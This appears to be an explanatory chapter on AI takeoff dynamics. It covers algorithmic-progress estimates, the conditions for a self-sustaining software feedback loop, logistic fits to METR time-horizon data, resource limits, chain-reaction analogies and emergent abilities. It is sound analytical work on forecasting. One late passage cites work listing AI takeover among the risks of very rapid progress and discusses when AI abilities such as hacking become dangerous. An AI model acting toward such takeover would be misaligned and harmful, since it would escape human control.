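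Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that better algorithms made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for that gain in small models. They removed innovations one at a time from a modern Transformer and measured how much more computation it needed to perform equally well. Most of the innovations increased efficiency by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to Transformers from the LSTM, an older design, increased it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

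Larger models gave a different result. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and training data, multiplies the gain by 3.7 at those budgets, and improvements that help equally at every scale multiply it by only 2.6. Measured in doublings, 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain therefore comes from Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, which help mainly in large models.

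The dependence of algorithmic gains on scale weakens the case for a software-only loop in two ways. Part of the measured growth in efficiency came from larger training runs, which made existing ideas more valuable, so the usual estimates of r overstate what research could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. The best ideas also become harder to find, because an algorithm that would greatly improve a large model may show only ordinary gains in a small test.

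The choice of baseline can even determine whether any progress is measured. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a method that activates only part of the model for each word. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but remains twice that of an ordinary Transformer throughout.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme equation to illustrate the problem. In it, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. If training compute stays at 100, better algorithms raise capability until efficiency reaches 100, when capability is 10,000. Further algorithmic improvements then have no effect until training compute increases.

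They also give the best reply, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected their compute to keep growing. If compute were fixed, researchers would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The historical record can't show how well that would work, since the leading companies have never had to try it.

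The evidence for scale dependence is also mixed. Ho and colleagues tested whether innovations had changed how quickly performance improves with scale, and their statistical fit suggested that any change was negligible. Gundlach's controlled experiments provide more direct evidence, but the largest model had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a very long extrapolation. Gundlach's reconstruction accounts for a 3,360-fold gain rather than 22,000-fold, and it stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

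### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available estimates into one test of *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning AI progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. It occurs if:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of AI capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the ECI, Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Multiplying efficiency by e, or about 2.7, adds 6.5 points to the index, so a doubling adds about 4.5. That figure depends on the assumption that better algorithms raise the index as much as an equal increase in training compute would, and Gundlach's results cast doubt on this.

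Nobody has measured how much research effort each ECI point adds, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much each point would have to add for efficiency to keep doubling at the same pace. They got 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. When efficiency doubles, AI gains 4.5 points. At 15 per cent a point, that roughly doubles research effort, which is just enough to support the next doubling of efficiency.

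For comparison, they roughly estimated how much each point has added to productivity since early 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by just under half, which is too little to keep up the pace.

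The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A productivity gain for staff also raises research effort by a smaller percentage, because it doesn't add compute.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had made researchers 1.4 times as productive and the next eight had raised that to 4 times, each of the later points would have added about 13 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising, so their model doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

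### How errors in the inputs change the result

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for all stages of training combined. The table shows how the result changes across this range, assuming that research effort still triples every year and the index still gains 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

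| Yearly growth in efficiency | r | Effort needed per ECI point | Product, staff 4 times as productive | Product, 2 times | Product, 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

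Only the highest estimates of progress and productivity together pass the test, and even they fail once the bottleneck is included. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making staff four times as productive raises total effort by only 59 per cent, or about 3 per cent per ECI point. The product in the bottom row then falls from 1.18 to 0.39.

The threshold depends about as much on the growth of research effort as on the growth of efficiency. If effort had doubled each year instead of tripling, the threshold would fall from 15 per cent to about 10. The threshold could also easily be higher than 15 per cent. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that research effort was growing faster than the calibration assumes. A 30 per cent error in the 6.5 could put the threshold as low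 as 12 per cent or as high as 22.

So the conclusion that the loop was too weak, on average, between early 2025 and mid-2026 would still hold under most plausible errors. It gives much less assurance about the latest models, whose gain per point could be well above the average. AI companies hold most of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff and compute, and how much AI contributes to their research.

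### Narrow and broad acceleration

The loop requires AI to be good at improving AI algorithms, a much narrower ability than doing most of the work in an economy. Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capabilities, which help with algorithmic research, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output. Of the two, only narrow capabilities enter their condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate. AI could therefore improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, but slowly at messier work, for example because there is too little data to learn from.

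A narrow acceleration might also be short. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes, each using half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training only 1.8 times as efficient overall, and further improvements to it can't raise the total gain above 2 times. Progress would surge and then stall unless AI learned to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt".

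Some processes also have little room to improve. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches half the possible speed, it can become at most twice as fast. AI is likely to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, as it does for code that makes a model run faster. Testing a new model design takes far more resources.

An experiment by METR fits this pattern. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, after people had already made considerable progress on the task. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt, much sooner than the returns from paying people to do the work. The experiment tested only one optimisation task, and a more capable agent's results might level off later.

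A spurt could still have lasting effects if it led to a more general discovery. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that, while trying to improve its benchmark scores, discovers how to learn from far fewer examples and how to keep learning after release. Its successors could then improve at the messier work where progress had lagged.

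## Logistic fits and the case for a ceiling

Growth that speeds up and then slows toward a limit follows an S-curve, and some analysts argue that AI ability as a whole may already be on one. They usually fit a logistic curve to past measurements and see where it levels off.

### Fitting a logistic curve

A logistic curve has three unknowns: the ceiling K, the early growth rate k, and the midpoint t₀, the date at which the curve reaches half its ceiling:

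A = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

An analyst chooses the three values that bring the curve closest to the measurements, usually by minimising the sum of squared errors. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the formula reduces to A ≈ Ke^(−kt₀) × e^(kt). This is an exponential in which the ceiling and the midpoint appear only in the combined factor Ke^(−kt₀). Doubling the ceiling and delaying the midpoint by one doubling time leaves the early curve almost unchanged, so early data can't distinguish a low ceiling with an early midpoint from a high ceiling with a late one.

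In this invented example, two curves with ceilings a hundredfold apart both pass within 4 per cent of all five measurements:

| Year | Measurement | Curve with ceiling 50 | Curve with ceiling 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 1.95 | 1.97 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 7.00 | 7.14 | 6.93 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| 6 | – | 28.8 | 46.4 |
| 10 | – | 47.9 | 532 |

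The two curves have slightly different growth rates, 70 and 64 per cent a year, which is enough to hide the difference in their ceilings. The lower curve is a quarter of the way to its ceiling at year 4 and reaches its midpoint at 5.6 years, while the upper curve reaches its midpoint at 13.3 years.

### Hubbert's oil forecast

The geologist M. King Hubbert used this kind of reasoning to forecast American oil production, and his forecast at first succeeded but later failed. In 1956 he argued that total oil extracted would follow an S-curve, so annual production would peak near the curve's midpoint. He took the ceiling from estimates of how much oil the country could ever recover, rather than fitting it to production data. If the total was 150 billion barrels, production would peak in about 1965, and if it was 200 billion, in about 1970.

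US oil production did peak in 1970, and it fell for most of the next four decades. Horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing then opened up shale deposits, and production passed the 1970 record in 2018. Hubbert's ceiling was roughly right for the techniques of his time. His success also depended on independent evidence about where the ceiling was, and nobody has such evidence for AI.

### Successive S-curves

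A series of technologies that each level off can still produce steady exponential growth. Computing power is the usual example. According to Princeton CITP, it grew about 60 per cent a year for several decades, a roughly ten-billion-fold improvement. Engineers sustained this growth by replacing techniques as they neared their limits. Suppose each new technique eventually multiplies ability by ten, and one arrives every three years. Ability then grows tenfold every three years on average, or doubles about every 11 months, for as long as new techniques keep coming. If they stop, growth ends when the last S-curve flattens, and no one could have predicted the date from the earlier trend.

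Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, proved a related result for a fixed number of technologies whose effects multiply and whose midpoints are evenly spaced. Ability grows exponentially before the first midpoint, its growth rate falls as each technology passes its midpoint, and it levels off after the last. With three technologies, the growth rate drops from about 3 to 2, then 1, then 0. Steady exponential growth therefore requires new technologies.

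### S-curves in METR's time-horizon data

METR (2026) uses a logistic curve to model each AI's chance of success as a function of the logarithm of task length. Each curve describes one AI at one time, so it implies no ceiling on the horizons of later AIs.

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The midpoint was 6 June 2025, so on this fit growth had already begun to slow. METR's own logistic fit had put the midpoint far in the future.

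The disagreement comes partly from how each side measured errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10 per cent error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, so a 10 per cent error on a 3-hour horizon counts as much as a 100 per cent error on an 18-minute one, and the latest models dominate the fit. The S-curve's average squared error was about a twelfth of the exponential's, but the S-curve had an extra parameter and had been fitted to minimise that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

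They also built a model with two S-curves, in which an AI system's horizon is its base ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning. Reasoning means training a system to work through a problem in steps, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. The midpoint was 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives.

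The preprint offers this as a plausible alternative to the exponential and says it isn't a rigorous forecast. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

### Have later models passed the forecast?

The single-curve fit implies a specific ceiling, because a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons as 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, the models released on either side of June 2025. If the curve passes near those points, its ceiling is between about 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes.

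| Model | METR's estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | – |

On 3 January, five weeks before the preprint, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) quoted almost the same figure as the first row. But the figure's interval, which *how to game the metr plot* cites as a reason for distrusting the chart, was wide enough to include the implied ceiling. The Opus 4.6 result rules out that ceiling, since even the bottom of its range is above it. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the last row from METR's November update, along with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is more than ten times the implied ceiling. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, but the systematic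 error that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3, is far too small to explain that difference.

The single S-curve has therefore failed. The two-part model predicted a slowdown that hasn't appeared so far, but this model is harder to judge. The slowdown was due to start only about five months before METR's update, and a new breakthrough could explain its absence without contradicting the model.

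There is reason to expect growth to slow eventually. *METR Time Horizons* found that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. A company can expand reinforcement learning much faster than its total computing power only while it uses a small share of that power. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown had not happened by November.

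The failure of one logistic curve doesn't establish that growth is exponential. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four types of curve to data up to GPT-5.2, and all four fitted about equally well. The exponential put month-long tasks in September 2028 and an accelerating curve put them in November 2027, while the curve with a ceiling almost never reached them. When the analyst tried a finite-time blowup, its estimated date barely moved from the initial assumption, so the data provided as little evidence about a blowup as about a ceiling. A commenter from METR replied that results going back to 2019 favour an exponential or something slightly faster. The analyst refitted all the curves with the older models included, and they still fitted about equally well.

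*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for faster-than-exponential growth by changing the measure. It defines an AI's horizon as the task length at which the AI is as reliable as METR's human testers, instead of the length at which it succeeds half the time. An AI that matched people at every length would then have an infinite horizon, the kind of harmless infinity that Ord describes.

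### If compute growth slows

Time horizons could grow more slowly without approaching any ceiling. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) observe that OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons both grew exponentially from around 2019 to 2025. They assume that horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that progress in efficiency depends only on experimental compute. In the long run, the growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to that of compute, as in the semi-endogenous model, and so is the growth rate of the horizon. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon eventually halves too.

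One testable step in this argument is that, among models trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation within the families, though the largest models fell somewhat below the line. Correcting for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data raised the figure to 95 per cent.

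In OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in 2025, its compute grows at close to the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. On this path, AI reaches a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. It reaches an 80 per cent success rate seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer for the 80 per cent milestone because more of the progress toward it comes after the slowdown.

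Progress has since been faster than both dates imply. A working month is about 167 hours, a little over two doublings from GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one working week. At 3.6 months per doubling, reaching it would take less than eight months. An increase from threefold to tenfold growth a year slightly more than doubles the horizon's growth rate, so for the proportional rule to hold, the growth rate of compute would also have to have more than doubled. However, the slowdown in spending is still to come, and the rule might describe its effect even if the starting point was wrong.

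The model also rules out a software-only acceleration by assumption, because experimental compute is its only input and AI researchers therefore can't add to progress. In its original study, in the version titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat. Horizons have now reached tens of hours, the level at which METR also expected substantial automation of AI research, which would speed up the trend.

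### Ceilings on tests and ceilings on ability

A percentage score can't rise above 100, even if the ability it measures keeps growing. Suppose an AI's ability rises by one unit a year on a scale like that of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its score on a test is a logistic function of the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty. Its yearly scores might be 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95 per cent. These scores follow an S-curve even though the AI's ability rose at a constant rate.

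The same effect spoils attempts to find a blowup. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking exercise by campedersen, fitted hyperbolas to five series, including scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The MMLU scores were already so close to 100 per cent that a hyperbola was the wrong shape for them. Only one of the five series curved toward a finite date, and it was a count of research papers about "emergent" AI behaviour, which measures researchers' interest more than AI's ability.

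Time horizon has no built-in maximum, which is one of its main advantages. But Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer. A higher score shows that a model is better, but the size of the gap doesn't show how much better. If so, a chart of scores alone can't show whether progress is exponential or hitting a wall.

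A model can also score high and still have room to improve. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and that none of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

### Chips, power, capital and data

A stronger case for a plateau starts from the resources AI progress consumes. More compute requires chip factories, power stations and grid connections, which take years to build. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), points out that making a chip takes three months and shipping parts from China by sea takes three weeks, regardless of the customer's intelligence. Such delays set a minimum generation time. They limit how fast ability can rise from one generation to the next, but not how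 high it can eventually go.

Money may set a firmer limit. If an annual computing bill of $50 billion tripled every year, it would reach about $109 trillion after seven years, roughly the size of the world economy. Cheaper chips would postpone the problem, but spending can't grow much faster than output for long unless AI raises output. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up but each further unit cost more.

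Training data is becoming a similar cost. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that builds practice tasks for reinforcement learning one specialism at a time. To teach a model about cross-border company buyouts, for example, a firm hires an expert to design realistic documents, a task and the criteria for success. If every field needs its own tasks, general ability will rise only as fast as people can build them. But AI is starting to do parts of this work, such as interviewing the experts.

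Friction inside the research process could also slow progress. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding agents and compute to a problem produces more repetition and waste. It cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. In the growth equation, this friction is a large b, which slows growth but doesn't by itself create a ceiling.

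### Tasks whose answers are hard to check

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. METR's November update included some tasks of this sort. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

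*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) uses this to argue against a rapid rise to general superintelligence. An AI needs a supply of problems of a given kind to become good at solving them, and for most human work those problems come only from slow, expensive contact with the real world. An AI that had automated its own research might therefore be superb at research but mediocre at much else.

This would produce different ceilings for different abilities. It is a weaker argument that AI research will level off, because much of that research consists of code and experiments with measurable results, though choosing which experiments to run may need judgement.

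### Naam's sceptical case

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, and he expects very fast progress compared with almost any other technology. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he denies that this will become a runaway process. He estimates from the best current data that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

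Smith summarizes the supporting argument in four points. AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Each gain in ability produces a smaller speed-up than the last. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Finally, there was no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

The figure of five to ten is in line with the 15 per cent threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. Once the compute bottleneck is included, the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported adds only about 3 per cent per ECI point, a fifth of the threshold. A twofold gain adds about 1.4 per cent, roughly a tenth. A loop at a fifth of the critical strength would still eventually make progress 25 per cent faster than outside investment alone, and a loop at a tenth would make it 11 per cent faster.

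Naam's appeal to diminishing returns does not by itself rule out finite-time blowup, because every model in this debate allows ideas to get harder to find, and some still blow up. His conclusion depends on the measured strength of the feedback loop, and the best reply is that the measurements describe AI systems that are already out of date.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, gives mathematics as a precedent. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research shares the features that made this possible, since computers can check the results and much of the progress comes from persistence and combining known ideas. The analogy is weakest where a result needs a large training run, because checking a proof uses very little experimental compute by comparison. In *Responding to objections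 to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 but grants that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

Later evidence has weakened the fourth point most. Naam wrote in September, before METR attributed most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI and before OpenAI published data showing that pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. He acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be the next to do so.

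### The height of the ceiling

In a preface to Naam's essay, Smith wrote that the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" whether or not there was an explosion. His point applies to any argument for a plateau, because a ceiling protects people only if it is below, or not far above, the level at which AI becomes dangerous.

The logistic equation shows how little a high ceiling helps. Suppose ability starts far below some dangerous level and grows at an initial rate of 40 per cent a year. The table shows how much later it reaches that level on a logistic curve than on an exponential with no ceiling at all:

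| Height of the ceiling | Delay |
|---|---|
| Below the dangerous level | never reaches it |
| 1.1 times the dangerous level | 6 years |
| 2 times | 1.7 years |
| 10 times | 3 months |
| 100 times | 9 days |

Faster growth would shorten all these delays. A ceiling ten times above the dangerous level might one day be obvious in the data, but it would therefore give people almost no extra time to prepare.

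A takeoff could also be dangerous without near-infinite growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers a century of technological progress compressed into a decade, and lists AI takeover and highly destructive technologies among the resulting challenges. This tenfold speed-up is compatible with an S-curve if the plateau is high enough. A plateau may also be temporary. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) separates the software feedback loop from other parts of AI development that could feed back on themselves, so software progress could stall at the limit of what existing chips allow and resume when better chips arrive.

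There is little evidence about how high the ceiling is, but human ability doesn't seem to be a natural stopping point. Naam thinks narrow superintelligence is already here, and Patel says that in every field where AI can practise thousands of times against checkable answers, it has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. There is no comparable record for work that depends on judgement. AI could level off near or below human performance at such work and still far exceed it at programming or hacking, so the danger would depend on which abilities had high ceilings.

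## Thresholds and phase transitions

Writers on AI use "phase transition" for three separate claims. The first is that a feedback loop becomes self-sustaining when its strength passes a critical value, as a nuclear chain reaction does. The second is that a single AI model abruptly gains an ability as it is scaled up or trained. The third is that the whole research system might change qualitatively when AI takes over the last tasks that people do. Each could be true without the others. Most of the experiments concern the second claim, although it has the least to do with takeoff.

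### The chain-reaction model

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. The disturbance from each neutron dies away in a small pile, but in a large enough one it grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea prompts less than one further idea on average, while a few people build a whole theory from it. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical, but admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument.

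The *gain*, g, is the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement produces in the next cycle. An initial improvement of 1 leads to g, then g², then g³. If g is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − g). The critical value is 1, as it is for the return to research in growth theory.

| Gain per cycle | Total after 10 cycles | After 100 cycles | After 1,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8.0 | 19.9 | 20 |
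| 0.99 | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 170 | 2.1 million |

A gain of 0.95 multiplies the initial push 20-fold in total, and a gain of 0.99 multiplies it 100-fold. With a gain of 1.01 the total grows without limit, but the improvement per cycle takes 70 cycles to double, which would be 35 years if a cycle took six months. After ten cycles, the totals for 0.99 and 1.01 differ by only 9 per cent. A loop can therefore cross the threshold without a sudden change. Gains just below the threshold also matter, because a loop at 0.99 makes outside research effort a hundred times as productive as it would be without feedback.

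*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the threshold with the first artificial chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced at the University of Chicago in December 1942. The gain in a reactor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers of uranium. With layer 57 in place, his team withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod in steps. The neutron level rose and then settled after each step except the last, when it kept climbing. It doubled every two minutes and had grown about 16,000-fold when Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

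The gain was only 1.0006, so each doubling took about 1,155 generations. The reaction was slow enough to control because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came from the later breakdown of fission products rather than from fission itself. Without these delayed neutrons, the gain would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced a gain of 1.0006, the feedback would have been just as strong, but the generation time would have been about 1,200 times shorter and the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

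AI research also has slow loops, through chips, and fast ones, through software. Yudkowsky described three cases. In a "fizzle", the gain is below 1. In a "combustion", it is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. In an "explosion", the fast loops alone have a gain well above 1, so an AI can improve itself repeatedly before anyone builds a new chip factory. A total gain above 1 is therefore not enough for a sudden takeoff if it depends on the slow loops.

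Yudkowsky did not offer the reactor as evidence that AI will behave the same way. In his 2008 essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he explains that uranium atoms repeat the same event, whereas a self-improving AI has to invent a new improvement each time. At best, the AI's gain would be an average over many different discoveries.

The analogy also fails because extra neutrons do not change a reactor's gain, at least until the pile heats up. The gain depends on the uranium and the control rods, which people can adjust separately. In AI research, improvements can change the gain. More able AI might raise it, which would make growth super-exponential, but ideas might also get harder to find, which would lower it. A loop that crosses the threshold may therefore not stay above it. If each doubling of ability lowered the gain by 0.02, for example, a loop that began at 1.01 would drop to 0.99 after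 one doubling.

### From nearly complete to complete automation

The gain could also jump if people handed over the last tasks that only they could do. Suppose that research consists of tasks done one after another. People still do a share h of the original work, and AI does the rest s times as fast as people did. Research then speeds up by a factor of:

1 / [h + (1 − h)/s]

| Share of work left to people | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI 10,000 times as fast |
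|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |
| None | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

If AI is ten times as fast as people, automating the last 1 per cent of the work makes research only 9 per cent faster. If AI is 10,000 times as fast, the same step makes research about a hundred times faster. The size of the jump depends on how much faster than people AI is at everything else when it becomes able to do the last task. A long delay before full automation would therefore make the final change more abrupt, since AI would keep improving at the other tasks.

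The calculation exaggerates the jump in two ways. People would probably hand over the last 1 per cent in pieces, and reducing their share to 0.1 per cent would already make research about 900 times as fast in the right-hand column. The formula also leaves out experimental compute, which could keep research slow even after people had handed over their last task. Both points make a smooth transition more likely, though it could still be very quick.

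*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the predictions of Davidson's takeoff model. The model predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. It predicts significantly superhuman AI within another year. The post compares this path to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Institutions that take several years to pass a law would experience such a rapid change as a jump, even though it is continuous.

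### Abrupt abilities in single models

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities were missing from small language models but present in large ones, and called these abilities emergent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models performed no better than chance on certain tasks until they reached some size, and then did much better.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) counts more than 100 reported abilities that appeared in language models only above a certain scale. A model with 13 billion parameters could do arithmetic, given a few worked examples in the prompt, after about 2.3 × 10²² training calculations. Above-chance performance on the general-knowledge test MMLU took about 13 times as much computation and a model with 175 billion parameters. Unlike the freezing point of water, these thresholds have changed.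 Developers have since trained models with fewer than 10 billion parameters that do better on MMLU than the 175-billion-parameter model did.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer consists of ten symbols, and a model gets each one right with the same probability. Under exact-match scoring, it gets credit only if all ten are right, so its score is that probability raised to the tenth power:

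| Accuracy per symbol | Exact-match score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy per symbol can improve steadily while the exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer's group rescored the same kinds of task with smoother measures, many of the sudden gains became gradual.

A jump that arises this way can still matter, because one bad step can make a research project fail. If a project has 100 essential steps and the AI can't recover from mistakes, its chance of success is 0.6 per cent when each step is 95 per cent reliable, 37 per cent at 99 per cent, and 90 per cent at 99.9 per cent. A company would see AI go from useless to useful even though the reliability of each step had improved smoothly. Tracking that reliability helps mainly with predicting the change.

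Another explanation is that improvement in one general skill improved many others. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites research that attributes the new abilities to training models to follow instructions and to their ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which improves predictably with model size.

Abrupt change can also happen while a single network trains. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. One network got nearly all its training examples right within about a thousand steps but kept failing on examples it hadn't seen. Close to a million steps later, it got those right too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

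Neel Nanda and colleagues then analysed a network that had learned modular addition. They found that it had gradually built a general method based on sines and cosines while still relying on memorised answers. Its accuracy on new examples jumped late, when it discarded what it had memorised. As with the emergent abilities, the usual score did not reflect the gradual change that preceded the jump.

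A smooth measure can also hide an abrupt change. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) measured the vocabulary and variety of the text that small models produced during training, and found reorganisations that did not appear in the standard loss curve. A steady fall in pretraining loss is therefore weak evidence that a model's behaviour is changing steadily.

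Researchers broadly agree that pretraining loss falls predictably with scale and that all-or-nothing scoring can create apparent jumps. They still disagree about how many real jumps remain, partly because they define "emergent" differently. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Wei's definition relies on comparison with smaller models, so if developers had trained only large models, nobody would have known which abilities were emergent. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence*, other studies use the word for any ability that developers did not explicitly train.

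Even a real jump in one network would be little evidence about takeoff. The networks in these experiments don't help build their successors, so there is no feedback loop whose strength could cross 1. Separate jumps also tend to average out. If 100 abilities each appear suddenly but at evenly spaced levels of computation, the total number of abilities rises in a nearly straight line. An index built from many benchmarks would likewise smooth out the jumps. But a jump in one ability could speed up the whole system if the lack of that ability were the bottleneck, for example if AI suddenly became good at choosing experiments after it had automated the rest of research.

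### The Christiano and Yudkowsky dispute

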